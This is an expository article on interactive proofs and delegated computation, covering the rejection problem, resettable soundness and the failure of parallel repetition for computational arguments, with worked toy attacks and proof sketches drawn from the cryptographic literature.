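The worker can't read the client's message, but it can compute on it. For example, it can prepare a reply that is correct if a hidden bit is 0 and wrong if the bit is 1. When the worker sees whether the client accepts, it learns something about the hidden message, which contains the test inputs. Cryptographers call this the rejection problem. Badrinarayanan, Khurana and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Interactive Delegation for Low-Space Non-Deterministic Computation*, say their own scheme has this problem, and that a prover can learn the verifier's whole secret key by seeing which of many specially made proofs the verifier accepts.

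### Learning a 128-bit secret in 128 sessions

For example, in a toy scheme based on the public-coin protocol for isomorphic graphs, the verifier tosses 128 coins in advance and reuses them in every session. As in the original protocol, the coins determine which relabellings the verifier checks.

During setup, the verifier generates 128 pairs of encryption keys and publishes them. For each pair, it keeps one of the two decryption keys and deletes the other. A secret string b of 128 random bits records which keys it kept, with 0 for the first key of a pair and 1 for the second.

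A proof is a single message. For each pair, the prover makes a new shuffled graph H. It encrypts the relabelling between H and G₀ under the first key, and the relabelling between H and G₁ under the second. For each pair, the verifier decrypts the one relabelling it can read, and it accepts if all 128 are correct.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, each H matches at most one of them, so at most one relabelling in each pair can be correct. The published keys contain no information about b, because the verifier generated both keys in each pair the same way. A cheating prover has to guess all 128 bits, so the soundness error is 2⁻¹²⁸.

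Now suppose the prover sees the accept bit. It takes two isomorphic graphs whose relabelling it knows and prepares an honest proof, except that it encrypts garbage under the first key of pair 1. If the verifier rejects, it must have read the garbage, so the first bit of b is 0. If it accepts, the bit is 1. In the next session the prover does the same with pair 2, and after 128 sessions it knows all of b.

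In session 129, the prover claims that two non-isomorphic graphs are isomorphic. For each pair, it shuffles G₀ if the bit is 0 and G₁ if it is 1, so every relabelling the verifier can read is correct. The verifier is certain to accept, although s × e for 129 sessions is only 129 × 2⁻¹²⁸. The first 128 statements were all true, so this is the first false statement the verifier accepts, though it had probably rejected around 64 proofs of true ones.

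The prover can also stop early and guess the remaining bits of the secret. After t sessions, its guess is right with probability 1/2¹²⁸⁻ᵗ, so each accept bit doubles its chance of success. After 118 sessions, the chance is one in 1,024.

When each proof is a single message and the prover learns only whether the verifier accepted, each accept bit can at most double the prover's chance of cheating. If P\* can cheat with probability p after t sessions, a lone prover without access to the verifier's decisions could run P\* and guess the t accept bits. All its guesses would be right with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so it could cheat in one session with probability at least p/2ᵗ. That probability can't exceed the single-session bound e, so p is at most 2ᵗ × e.

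### New keys and hidden decisions

The client can avoid the leak by using a new key for every session, but then it has to repeat its computationally intensive preparation for every job. Replacing the key only after a rejection is enough. Until the first rejection, the verifier accepts every session, so a lone prover can imitate its decisions without knowing the secret. The chance of a false acceptance in t sessions with one key is then at most t × e, as it is for a verifier with no secret.

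In the toy scheme, a prover that puts garbage in one pair has a 1/2 chance of being rejected, and a rejection makes everything it has learned useless. It gets through all 128 pairs without a rejection with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the same as its chance of guessing b at the start.

In Chung and colleagues' definition of soundness, the cheating worker chooses the inputs for as many jobs as it likes, but the attack ends at the first rejection. In their first scheme, making a new key takes the client about as much work as the original preparation, so a worker could burden the client heavily by giving wrong answers on purpose. In their second scheme, the client outsources the preparation too, in an extra exchange of four messages, and its own work grows only with a power of the logarithm of F's running time. They say that replacing the key then takes so little work that the client needn't hide whether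 it accepts or rejects.

Chung and colleagues also describe a version in which the client holds several keys and prepares replacements in the background during ordinary jobs. This version is meant to handle accidental errors, and the client can run out of keys if the errors come too close together. If the worker is cheating, they suggest finding another worker.

Gennaro, Gentry and Parno instead assume that the worker never learns the client's decisions. A lone prover then has no accept bits to imitate, and the bound of t × e holds again. According to Chung and colleagues, the two definitions are equivalent if the client stores nothing between jobs except its secret key. Hiding the decision may be hard in practice, though, because a client that rejects an answer will probably react, for example by withholding payment or sending the job to someone else, and the worker may notice.

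### Proofs whose accept bits reveal nothing

Another approach is to design the proofs so that the prover learns nothing from the accept bit. A scheme is called designated-verifier if checking a proof requires a secret key. It has reusable soundness if it stays sound when the prover sees the accept bits of many earlier proofs checked with the same key.

The verifier can safely reuse its secret if, for any fixed public key, every proof that the prover could send for any statement is accepted either for almost all of the secrets the verifier might hold or for almost none. The prover can then predict each accept bit, so seeing the bit gives it almost no new information. If each prediction is wrong with probability at most δ, a prover in a single session can simulate the other sessions by using predictions in place of the verifier's decisions. The chance of a false acceptance in t sessions is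 therefore at most t × (e + δ), where e is the soundness error of a single session. For an argument, the predictions must also be efficient to compute.

The toy scheme fails this condition badly, because the verifier accepts with probability exactly 1/2 when one pair in the proof is garbage. The leak comes from faulty proofs of true statements, which the definition of soundness in one session doesn't cover. False statements don't cause it, since the verifier rejects them for almost every b.

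If anyone can check a proof without a secret, the prover learns nothing from the accept bit, because it can compute the bit in advance. But such schemes may need stronger assumptions. The publicly checkable short non-interactive proofs that Badrinarayanan and colleagues surveyed in 2018 relied on non-standard assumptions, while several schemes with a secret key relied on standard ones.

*Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs* (Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein, 2011) constructs a two-message scheme for any polynomial-time computation that stays sound even when the worker learns every decision the verifier makes. The scheme needs no preparation stage, but it relies on a new assumption of the "knowledge of exponent" type. The basic version of that assumption says roughly that anyone who is given two numbers and returns both raised to the same power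 must know that power. Badrinarayanan and colleagues consider such assumptions non-standard because the assumptions restrict how an attacker is supposed to compute.

More recently, researchers have looked for reusable soundness under more general assumptions. Ghosal, Komargodski and Waters (2025), in *Reusable Designated Verifier NIZK from Lossy Trapdoor Functions*, construct reusable zero-knowledge arguments for every statement that has a short, efficiently checkable witness. They use lossy trapdoor functions, which come in two kinds that are hard to tell apart. One kind can be inverted with a secret key, and the other loses most of the information about its input. This is a result about zero-knowledge, so it doesn't by itself give a client a quick way to check a long computation.

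*System and Method for Designated-Verifier Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Arguments Using Batch Arguments* (Alamati and Chakraborty, 2026) describes another reusable scheme, based on short proofs that many statements are all true. Alamati and Chakraborty published it in July as a technical disclosure, without peer review, so their claim that it is reusable is less reliable than a theorem that other cryptographers have checked.

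## What goes wrong when the prover can restart the verifier?

Even a verifier with no long-term secret must hide its random coins from the prover until the protocol reveals them. If the prover can restart the verifier with the same coins, it can use what it learned about them in one run to cheat in the next. A protocol with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ can then fail after a single restart.

Micali and Reyzin define resettable soundness by treating a verifier with fixed coins as a function that maps the statement and the prover's messages so far to the verifier's next message. The prover may query this function any polynomial number of times, and it may use several copies of the verifier, each with its own coins. The protocol is resettably sound if the chance that any copy accepts a false statement is negligible.

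The prover can return to any point in a session by restarting the verifier and repeating its earlier messages. It can also leave a session half finished, restart the verifier to begin another, and later return to the first in the same way. Goyal and Sahai explain in *Resettably Secure Computation* that this gives the effect of interleaved sessions. A resettably sound protocol is therefore also concurrently sound.

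### Cheating in the graph protocol

Take the private-coin protocol for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic, with 40 rounds played one after another. Suppose the graphs are in fact isomorphic, and the verifier stops as soon as it gets a wrong answer. The cheating prover answers 0 in every round until the verifier stops. It then knows that the coin in that round was 1, so it restarts the verifier, repeats its earlier answers and corrects the last one. With only four rounds, and the coins 1, 0, 0, 1, the attack goes like this:

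| Run | Prover's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Rejected in round 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Rejected in round 4 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | Accepted |

The prover needs one restart for each coin that came up 1, so 40 rounds take at most 40 restarts, and 20 on average. If the verifier tossed fresh coins for each attempt, a prover with 41 attempts would succeed with probability at most 41 × 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in 27 billion.

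The verifier could hide its decision until the end, so that a rejected prover doesn't learn which answer was wrong. If the prover had to stick to one statement, it might then need up to 2⁴⁰ − 1 restarts. But a prover that can change the statement needs only one:

1. It claims that the path 1–2–3–4 and the star are not isomorphic, which is true. It can tell a shuffled path from a shuffled star, so it answers all 40 rounds correctly and learns all 40 coins. The verifier accepts.
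2. It restarts the verifier and claims that the path 1–2–3–4 and the path 2–4–1–3 are not isomorphic, which is false. The verifier uses the same 40 coins, and the prover repeats its 40 answers.

The attack also works if the verifier sends all 40 shuffled graphs in one message. Nothing looks wrong to the verifier, since it has accepted two claims and rejected none. Because changing the statement can help a cheating prover so much, cryptographers also study a weaker property, fixed-input resettable soundness, in which the prover must use the same statement in every session.

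### Learning a random string

Micali and Reyzin show that concurrent soundness does not imply resettable soundness by adding two opening messages to any concurrently sound protocol. The prover sends an n-bit string β, and the verifier reads a random n-bit string α from its coins. If β = α, the verifier accepts at once. Otherwise it reveals α, and the original protocol begins. A concurrent prover must send β before it learns anything about α, so it guesses correctly with probability 2⁻ⁿ in each session. A resetting prover can learn α, restart the verifier once with the same coins, and send β = α. Micali and Reyzin's other two separations depend on one-way functions and therefore cover only arguments. This one also covers proofs, and it needs neither an unproved assumption nor a public key.

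They also found the weakness in their own three-message protocol with a session counter, which was designed for real use. In it, the verifier publishes a key for a commitment scheme with a trapdoor. The trapdoor is a secret that lets its holder open a commitment to any value, and a prover that learns it can get a false statement accepted. The verifier proves that it knows the trapdoor using a one-message proof that depends on a shared random string. To create this string, the prover sends σ_P, the verifier replies with σ_V, and they take the exclusive-or of the two.

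Some shared strings can be prepared so that the verifier's proof reveals the trapdoor to whoever prepared them. A prover that knows σ_V in advance can force any shared string it wants. For example, if it wants 0110 and σ_V is 1011, it sends 1101. So it runs the protocol once to see σ_V, restarts the verifier, forces the string it has prepared, and reads the trapdoor from the proof.

### Deriving the coins from the conversation

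Both attacks work because the verifier's coins stay the same when the prover changes its messages. Barak and colleagues fix this for public-coin protocols with a constant number of rounds. The verifier uses its random tape only to pick a seed for a pseudorandom function, and it computes its coins in each round by applying the function to the statement and the conversation so far. After a restart the verifier has the same seed, but a prover that changes anything it sent earlier gets coins that look new.

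In the public-coin protocol for isomorphic graphs, run as 40 parallel copies, the prover sends 40 shuffled graphs, the verifier replies with 40 coins, and the prover reveals the relabelling that each coin selects. If the verifier reads its coins directly from a reused tape, the prover can cheat with one restart, because it learns the coins and then prepares each shuffled graph to match. If the verifier instead computes its coins by applying the pseudorandom function to the shuffled graphs, a new set of graphs produces 40 new coins, and repeating an old set produces the old coins. Each new set lets the prover cheat with probability about 2⁻⁴⁰, so trying a billion sets gives it no better a chance than a billion sessions with fresh coins.

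The prover must send the verifier a message each time it tries to get suitable coins, because the seed is secret. If the coins came from a public hash function, the prover could search for suitable ones in private.

### Where the proof loses security

The proof that this works turns a resetting prover into one that runs a single ordinary session. Pass, Tseng and Wikström (2011), in *On the Composition of Public-Coin Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, trace the core of the argument to Goldreich and Krawczyk's work on zero-knowledge. Suppose a prover P\* sends the verifier q messages in total across its restarts and gets a false statement accepted with probability p. Let d be the number of times the verifier sends coins in one session.

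The proof begins by replacing the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. If P\* did noticeably worse after the change, it could serve as an efficient test for telling the two kinds of function apart, and no such test exists for a pseudorandom function. The lone prover L then works as follows:

1. L runs P\* and answers its messages with coins that it tosses itself. If P\* repeats a conversation, L repeats the coins.
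2. In advance, L picks d of P\*'s messages at random, one for each time the real verifier V will send coins. It forwards these to V and gives V's coins to P\*.
3. If the d messages all belong to the conversation in which P\* succeeds, L can complete its real session and V accepts.

In a public-coin protocol, V's messages are simply random strings, so P\* can't tell them from L's. L's choice is right with probability at least 1/qᵈ. Its chance of success can't exceed the one-session soundness error e, and therefore

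p ≤ qᵈ × e,

apart from a negligible term for the pseudorandom function.

With e = 2⁻¹²⁸ and q = 2³⁰ messages (about a billion), the bound is 2⁻⁹⁸ if the verifier sends coins once, 2⁻⁶⁸ for two rounds of coins, 2⁻³⁸ for three and 2⁻⁸ for four. For five rounds it exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. A negligible error stays negligible if the number of rounds d is constant as the statements get longer, because qᵈ is then a polynomial, but the proof fails if d grows.

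The argument doesn't carry over to private coins in general. After L forwards a message to V, P\* may restart and continue the same session differently. L then has to reply as V would, but V's reply may depend on coins that L can't see.

The proof is also harder if P\* can choose its statements along the way. The step that replaces the pseudorandom function needs an efficient way to recognise that P\* has cheated, but it may be hard to tell whether an accepted statement is false. Barak and colleagues solve this by requiring knowledge soundness, so that an extractor can try to recover a witness from the prover. If it finds one, the statement was true.

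### Protocols with many rounds

Sometimes a prover can exploit a large number of rounds. Suppose the public-coin protocol for graph isomorphism runs for 40 rounds in sequence on two graphs that are not isomorphic, and the verifier's coins come from a pseudorandom function. In each round the prover guesses the coin and sends a shuffled copy of the graph that fits its guess. If the guess is wrong, the prover restarts the verifier, repeats the earlier rounds, and sends a new shuffled graph to get a new coin. Each round takes two tries on average, so the prover convinces the verifier after about 40 restarts.

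Pass and colleagues show that running enough copies in parallel prevents this attack in any public-coin argument that already has a negligible soundness error. In the 40-round example, the prover would have to guess every copy's coins to get past a round. A restart gives it new coins for all the copies at once, so it can't guess them one copy at a time.

In general, the number of copies has to be at least k² log² n, where k is the number of rounds and n is the length of the statement. For 40 rounds and 1,024-bit statements, that is 160,000 copies if the logarithm is in base 2. The theorem is about how the numbers grow, so this figure only indicates the scale.

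The proof needs a better way to choose which messages to forward, because guessing succeeds too rarely when there are many rounds. L hides its real session at a random position among the copies. Before forwarding a message, L uses its own coins to run P\* ahead many times and estimate how likely P\* is to use that message in a successful conversation. After forwarding the message, L rewinds and reruns P\* until P\* builds on it. L can choose favourable coins for every copy except the one that V controls. A lemma that Ran Raz proved about two-prover games shows that, with enough copies, L's lack of control over one copy makes little difference.

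Like the constant-round repair, this one handles a prover that keeps to one statement. Pass and colleagues extend it to changing statements if the original protocol is also an argument of knowledge. But the honest prover can lose its privacy when the copies run in parallel. They also prove that a public-coin protocol for a hard problem needs roughly √m rounds to stay zero-knowledge in m parallel copies, if the simulator treats the verifier as a black box. The repair requires so many copies that the protocol has too few rounds to meet this bound.

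### Why black-box zero-knowledge fails

Soundness against a resetting prover unavoidably conflicts with black-box simulation, because such a prover can do everything to the verifier that a black-box simulator can, including returning it to earlier states. In the 40-round attack, for example, the prover guesses each coin and tries again after a wrong guess, just as the simulator for that protocol does.

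If a protocol is resettably sound and black-box zero-knowledge, its simulator almost never produces an accepting conversation for a false statement, since otherwise a resetting prover could cheat by running the simulator. As in the argument against three-message protocols with public keys, one can then efficiently test whether a statement is true by running the simulator. Barak and colleagues conclude that such protocols exist only for problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve without a prover's help.

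Resettable soundness would be easy to get without zero-knowledge. A prover could send a witness, and the verifier could check it without tossing any coins. To have both, Barak and colleagues use a simulator that reads the verifier's code, which a resetting prover cannot do. The technique comes from a constant-round public-coin protocol that Barak had devised shortly before, which works roughly as follows:

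1. The prover commits to the hash of some computer program. An honest prover can commit to anything.
2. The verifier sends a long random string r.
3. The prover proves that either the statement is true or the committed program outputs r, without revealing which.

The simulator commits to the verifier's own program, which outputs r when given the commitment. A cheating prover has to commit before it sees r, so it has almost no chance of choosing a program that outputs r. When r comes from a pseudorandom function, restarting the verifier doesn't help, because a new commitment brings a new r. The commitment is to a hash of the program because the program may be longer than any limit set in advance. The hash must be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Otherwise, the prover could swap programs later.

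With this method, Barak and colleagues prove that if collision-resistant hash functions exist, there are resettably sound zero-knowledge arguments for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose true statements have short, efficiently checkable witnesses. They also use these arguments to build constant-round protocols in the bare public-key model that protect the prover against restarts. Earlier constructions in that model had to assume that breaking the underlying problem takes close to exponential time.

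Resettably sound zero-knowledge proofs are much more restricted. Barak and colleagues show that they exist only for problems in P/poly, which a polynomial-time algorithm can solve given a short piece of advice for each input length. The pseudorandom-function repair works only against provers with bounded computing power. A prover with unlimited computing power can collect enough outputs to identify the seed by trying every possibility, and then search in private for messages that yield favorable coins.

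### Protecting both sides at once

Resettable soundness protects the verifier when the prover can restart it, and resettable zero-knowledge protects the prover when the verifier does the restarting. Barak and colleagues asked whether one protocol could do both. They achieved this for witness indistinguishability, a weaker kind of privacy in which the verifier can't tell which of several possible witnesses the prover used. *Resolving the Simultaneous Resettability Conjecture and a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Strategy* (Deng, Goyal and Sahai, 2009) gave the first protocol that does both with full zero-knowledge.

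They first built a resettably sound protocol that stays zero-knowledge when the verifier interleaves many sessions, then converted it into one that also protects the prover against restarts. The construction assumed collision-resistant hash functions, one-to-one one-way functions, and zaps, which are two-message witness-indistinguishable proofs. All known zaps require stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions.

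By 2013 researchers had removed the need for all three. Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues, in *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, replace the zaps. They report that Chung, Pass and Seth had already eliminated the hash functions, and Bitansky and Paneth the special one-way functions. Ordinary one-way functions are close to the weakest possible assumption, since zero-knowledge arguments for problems that are hard on average imply that they exist. But the new protocols need more rounds. The number of rounds grows without limit, though extremely slowly, in the witness-indistinguishable version, and like kᵋ in the zero-knowledge version, where k is the security parameter (the size setting of the cryptography) and ε can be any positive constant.

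Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues turn impossibility results into constructions. Kilian, Petrank and Rackoff had shown that a black-box simulator cannot handle a four-message protocol for a hard problem when the verifier interleaves many sessions in a particular nested order. A resetting prover can do essentially what such a simulator can. By the same proof, if the verifier and prover run many copies of the protocol in that order, with pseudorandom coins, at least one copy stays sound despite restarts. This also preserves witness indistinguishability.

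No suitable four-message protocol based only on one-way functions was known, so the construction adapts a later impossibility result that covers more rounds. In part of it, the verifier runs many copies in parallel and, at each round, drops out of some of them at random and counts them as accepted. With the right dropout probability and number of copies, the protocol as a whole stays sound against a limited number of restarts. Scheduling further copies raises that limit.

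### Verifiers without memory

A verifier that generates its coins pseudorandomly from a seed only needs to store the seed. The prover attaches all its earlier messages to each new one, and the verifier recomputes its own side of the conversation and replies. The prover can submit any conversation it likes, including two that start the same way and then diverge, so it can do whatever a resetting prover can. If the protocol is resettably sound, soundness still holds. Goyal and Sahai give a general transformation that turns a resettably secure protocol into one in which the party open to resets keeps no state.

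A stateless verifier cannot limit how often the prover tries, so several ways of protecting a reused secret stop working, such as counting sessions, remembering the statements on which a prover has failed, or replacing the key after a rejection. In the toy scheme where the verifier reuses 128 secret coins, a prover that can undo each key replacement by restarting the verifier can continue until it learns all 128.

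The same limit appears in computations other than proofs. Goyal and Sahai show that two parties can compute any efficient function together even if one can restart the other, but their definition of security lets the attacker repeat the computation with new inputs. This makes it useless for tasks such as finding out which of two people is richer without revealing either fortune. If the fortunes are at most a billion dollars, one person could find the other's with about 30 restarts by halving the range of possible values each time. The definition works well for a device that signs only messages of an approved kind, because repeating the computation only produces more approved signatures.

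Oded Goldreich, in *Two recent works on resettable security by Vipul Goyal and Amit Sahai*, points out that resettable security in this general sense doesn't imply concurrent security. The definition that allows restarts gives the attacker extra power in the ideal case too, so it can be easier to meet.

### Where restarts happen

The standard example is a smart card. Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues describe cards with no power supply of their own and no rewritable memory that survives a power cut, so anyone holding the card can reset it by disconnecting the power. Goldreich notes that this attack is natural when a device's coins are generated in advance and built into it. A card that can toss new coins after each restart is much safer, because each restart from the beginning is then another session.

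Virtual machines are harder to protect. Restoring a snapshot of the machine's memory also restores the state of the random-number generator. Even if the machine collects new randomness straight away, a snapshot taken in the middle of a session preserves the coins the verifier had already tossed. In the private-coin graph protocol, a prover that can restore the verifier to the moment after it sent a shuffled graph can try the other answer. The prover needs control over the snapshots to do this, which it might have if it runs the computer that hosts the verifier.

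Network services may be stateless by design. An attacker can overload a server by opening many sessions and never finishing them, and Goyal and Sahai suggest making servers stateless to prevent this. An AI judge that always gives the same output for the same input also resembles a verifier with fixed coins, if a prover can resubmit its case with small changes. In either situation the operator can cap the number of attempts, but must store the count where a restart doesn't erase it.

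## Does repeating a check many times in parallel make cheating harder?

A verifier can repeat a protocol on the same statement and accept only if every run succeeds. Running a four-message protocol 40 times in sequence takes 160 messages. Running it 40 times in parallel takes four, because each message combines the corresponding messages from all 40 runs.

If one run of a proof with a single prover has soundness error e, k parallel runs have error eᵏ. Cryptographers assumed the same was true of arguments until 1997, when Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor described arguments for which it is false.

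The bound of s × e on the expected number of false acceptances still holds for parallel runs, but it doesn't rule out a cheating prover winning all of them together.

### Why it works for proofs

Suppose the prover has unlimited computing power. Stop a run partway through, and let v be the prover's best chance of getting the verifier to accept from that point on. If two parallel runs have stopped at points with values v₁ and v₂, the prover's best chance of winning both is v₁ × v₂. One can check this by working backwards from the end:

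- After the last message, each verifier's decision depends only on its own coins. The two decisions are independent, so their probabilities multiply.
- When the verifiers are about to send messages, those messages are independent of each other, so the average of the product is the product of the averages.
- When the prover is about to send a pair of messages, the largest product comes from sending the best message in each run.

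At the start of the protocol, the prover's maximum chance of winning each run is e, so it wins both runs with probability at most e². The same reasoning gives a bound of eᵏ for k runs.

This reasoning fails for arguments because a prover with bounded computing power may learn something in one run that improves its best chance of success in another. A prover with unlimited power gains nothing this way, since it could work out the same thing by itself.

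### Swapping two ciphertexts

Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor's protocol, DD2, uses public-key encryption. Everyone has the public key, and the honest prover also has the decryption key. The encryption must be non-malleable, so that nobody can flip a hidden bit. One run has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a random bit b, encrypts it, and sends the ciphertext B.
2. The prover replies with a ciphertext C, which is supposed to contain the opposite bit.
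3. The verifier opens B by revealing b and the coins it used to encrypt it. Anyone can redo the encryption and compare.
4. The prover opens C in the same way. The verifier accepts if C opens correctly and its bit differs from b.

The honest prover decrypts B and encrypts the opposite bit. A prover without the decryption key must send C before it knows b, so it wins with probability about 1/2.

In two parallel runs, that prover can send each verifier the other one's ciphertext:

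| Message | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifier sends B₁, containing b₁ | Verifier sends B₂, containing b₂ |
| 2 | Prover sends B₂ | Prover sends B₁ |
| 3 | Verifier opens B₁ | Verifier opens B₂ |
| 4 | Prover opens B₂ | Prover opens B₁ |

Both verifiers now check whether b₁ and b₂ differ, so either both accept or both reject. The prover wins both runs with probability 1/2, whereas two independent guesses would both succeed with probability 1/4. Non-malleability doesn't prevent this, because the prover copies the ciphertexts unchanged and gets the coins that open each one from the verifier that made it. A verifier that compared the messages in the two runs would notice the swap, but plain repetition checks each run independently.

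As described, DD2 proves only that the prover has a key. A protocol like this becomes an argument for a statement if the prover may either prove the statement in an ordinary argument or play DD2. The honest prover uses the ordinary argument and needs no decryption key. A cheating prover plays DD2 and succeeds in two parallel runs with probability 1/2.

The version for k runs asks the prover for k − 1 ciphertexts, all different from B. After both sides open their ciphertexts, the verifier accepts if an odd number of the k bits are 1. In a single run, the prover must fix its k − 1 bits without knowing b, so it wins about half the time. In k parallel runs, it sends each verifier the ciphertexts of all the others. The verifiers then all check the same k bits, so the probability that they all accept is 1/2. If the runs were independent, this probability would be 2⁻⁴⁰ for k = 40.

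### Where the security proof breaks

The usual proof that repetition works starts like the proof of the s × e bound, with a lone prover L that runs P\*, plays k − 1 of the verifiers itself and leaves one run to the real verifier V. Here we assume that P\* wins all k runs too often, and must show that L wins its single run with probability above e.

If P\* wins all its runs with probability 1/10 and e is 1/2, running P\* once gives L no contradiction. L has to keep rewinding P\*, with new coins for the verifiers that L simulates, until an attempt goes well.

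In a three-message protocol, the prover sends the first message, the verifier replies with a challenge, and the prover answers. Once L has V's challenge, it can try as many challenges as it likes for the other runs, because V expects only one more message. L may be unable to tell whether V would accept an answer, since V's coins can be private. But it knows the other verifiers' coins, so it can use their decisions as a guide to V's.

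DD2 has one more message, and L must send C before V reveals its bit. Suppose P\* uses the swap and L plays the verifier in run 2. L then sends B₂ to V as C. L can make a new B₂ as often as it likes before sending it, but it can't tell which bit to encrypt, because that depends on b₁, which V has encrypted. L learns which bit it needed only when V opens B₁. By then L has already sent B₂ and can no longer replace the verifier that made it.

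### When parallel runs help the prover

If the verifier holds a secret, parallel runs can even make cheating easier. Pietrzak and Wikström (2012), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, give a four-message protocol in which both the verifier and the honest prover have the decryption key:

1. The verifier encrypts a random bit b and sends the ciphertext B.
2. The prover sends any other ciphertext C.
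3. The verifier decrypts C and sends back the result.
4. The prover names b, and the verifier accepts if it is right.

In each run, a cheating prover can have the verifier decrypt any ciphertext except the one it needs to read. If the encryption is designed to withstand such requests, the prover wins one run with probability about 1/2, and k sequential runs with probability about 2⁻ᵏ. But in two parallel runs, it can send the second verifier's ciphertext, B₂, to the first verifier and the first verifier's ciphertext, B₁, to the second. Each verifier decrypts the other's bit, so the prover can answer both correctly. With more parallel runs, it passes each verifier's ciphertext to the next, and its probability of winning all of them stays close to 1 however many there are.

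Sequential repetition also fails if the error comes from something all the runs share. Pietrzak and Wikström's simplest example is a verifier that holds the same secret bit in every run and accepts if the prover sends that bit. A guess that works once works in every run, so the error stays at 1/2. Repetition fails in the same way if all the runs use one public parameter that has some chance of being bad. They suggest measuring the error separately for each value of the parameter and requiring repetition to reduce it only for good values.

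### A protocol that no number of runs repairs

The messages in the k-run version of DD2 grow in proportion to k, so the error of a fixed protocol might still fall as the number of runs grows. For example, if a designer builds a protocol for 40 runs and the verifier repeats it 400 times, the attack works only within groups of 40, and the prover wins all ten groups with probability 2⁻¹⁰.

Pietrzak and Wikström close this gap with a single protocol. The prover chooses k, so k can always match the number of runs. The prover's list of ciphertexts could then be too long for a verifier with a fixed time limit, so the prover sends a short hash of the list instead. It then uses a universal argument, which is a protocol for showing that a long computation would have accepted. The verifier's work in a universal argument depends on the length of the claim, not the length of the computation.

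The resulting eight-message argument has an error of 3/4 in one run, and the error never falls below 1/17 for any polynomial number of parallel runs. If the runs behaved independently, ten would bring the error below 1/17, and 40 would bring it to about one in 100,000. The theorem assumes collision-resistant hash functions and a strong form of non-malleable commitment.

Pietrzak and Wikström don't settle whether repeating a fixed protocol with four to seven messages makes cheating harder as the number of runs grows. For four messages, they give a counterexample that works relative to an idealised group, where the parties can combine elements but learn nothing else about them. A proof that treats the prover and the verifier as black boxes would also apply in that setting, so no such proof can show that repetition makes cheating harder for all four-message arguments. They knew of no actual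 group that would make the counterexample concrete.

All of these protocols are private-coin, and their designers built them to fail. They rule out a general theorem for arguments, but they aren't evidence that a typical argument behaves this way.

### Two provers

Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor's four-message protocol can be rewritten as a game with two provers, who agree on a strategy beforehand and can't communicate during the questioning. Repetition was already known to be difficult in that setting, even when the provers have unlimited computing power. In an example by Uriel Feige, the verifier tosses a coin for each prover and shows each prover only its own. Each prover must name one of the two provers and say how that prover's coin landed, and they win if their answers agree and are correct. Whichever prover they name, the other has to guess, so they win half the time. They can also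 win two parallel runs half the time. Both name prover 1 in run 1 and prover 2 in run 2. Prover 1 answers both runs with its coin from run 1, and prover 2 answers both with its coin from run 2, so they win both runs if these two coins match. More runs eventually help. Raz proved that k parallel runs of a two-prover game with error e have error at most e^(αk), where α is a positive constant that depends on the game and can be very small when the messages are long. For games with any number of provers, an exponential fall in error is still a conjecture, according to *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (2026).

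### Short protocols and public coins

Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor proved that parallel repetition lowers the soundness error exponentially for arguments with at most three messages. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved the same for public-coin arguments with a constant number of rounds. Håstad, Pass and colleagues then removed the limit on rounds in *An Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorem*.

In a public-coin protocol, V's later messages are just random strings, so L can make up the rest of any conversation. Håstad and colleagues' version of L uses this as follows:

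1. L picks one of the k runs at random for V and plays the verifier in the others.
2. When V sends its coins for a round, L picks random coins for the other runs and gets P\*'s reply. It then plays the conversation to the end with random coins for every run, including V's.
3. If all k verifiers accept in this trial, L keeps the coins it picked for the current round and forwards P\*'s reply to V. Otherwise it rewinds P\* and picks again.

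If V's coins also came from successful trials, L would be certain to win. V's real coins are uniformly random, but the difference between the two is small when there are many runs. Suppose P\* wins all of 1,000 runs with probability 1/1,000. Learning that it won them all gives about ten bits of information, or about 0.01 bits per run if it is spread evenly. Raz's lemma about two-prover games shows that the average shift in a run's coins is at most √(log₂(1/p)/k), where p is P\*'s chance of winning all k runs. In this example, the bound is about 0.1.

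For public-coin protocols, Håstad and colleagues conclude that L wins its single run with probability at least

1 − 2√(log₂(1/p)/k) − 1/√k.

In the example this is about 0.77, which is impossible if the protocol has soundness error 1/2. For such a protocol, the formula requires 746 runs to guarantee an error of 2⁻⁴⁰. Chung and Liu later improved the analysis to the ideal rate of eᵏ, which requires only 40 runs.

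In both cases the guaranteed bound on the error doesn't fall below some negligible amount, because L has to search for successful trials and its running time grows with 1/p. If p is 2⁻⁴⁰, L needs about a trillion trials, so the original argument must be sound against provers that can do that much work.

The theorem also covers provers that interleave the runs in any order, since L only has to search each time V sends a message. It covers a verifier with a secret key too, if the verifier sends only random strings and uses the key only for its final decision. L can't compute that decision, so it again relies on the other verifiers' decisions.

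### Letting the verifier stop early

Private-coin arguments with more messages need a change to the verifier. In Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, the verifier stops and accepts with probability 1/(2m) at the end of each round, where m is the number of rounds. Otherwise it continues as before.

The change makes a single run less sound, because the verifier sometimes accepts without finishing its check. It finishes with probability at least 1/2, so a soundness error of 1/2 rises to at most 3/4. An honest prover is at least as likely to succeed as before.

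DD2 has two rounds, each consisting of a message from the verifier and a reply, so the verifier stops after each round with probability 1/4. A prover that guesses now wins a single run with probability 23/32, or about 72%, and two separate runs with probability about 52%. The swap wins both runs with probability only 233/512, or about 46%, because a verifier that stops after the first round never opens its ciphertext, and the prover can't open that ciphertext for the other verifier.

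Early stopping also repairs the security proof. L can't simulate how V will continue, because V's next message depends on hidden coins, but it can easily simulate a verifier that has stopped. To judge whether its current choices are good, L simulates continuations in which V stops at the end of this round and the other verifiers continue at random. These continuations are slightly unrepresentative, because V will probably not stop. But when there are many runs, some verifiers stop in almost every round anyway. If P\* has a reasonable chance of winning despite that, one more stop rarely changes that chance much.

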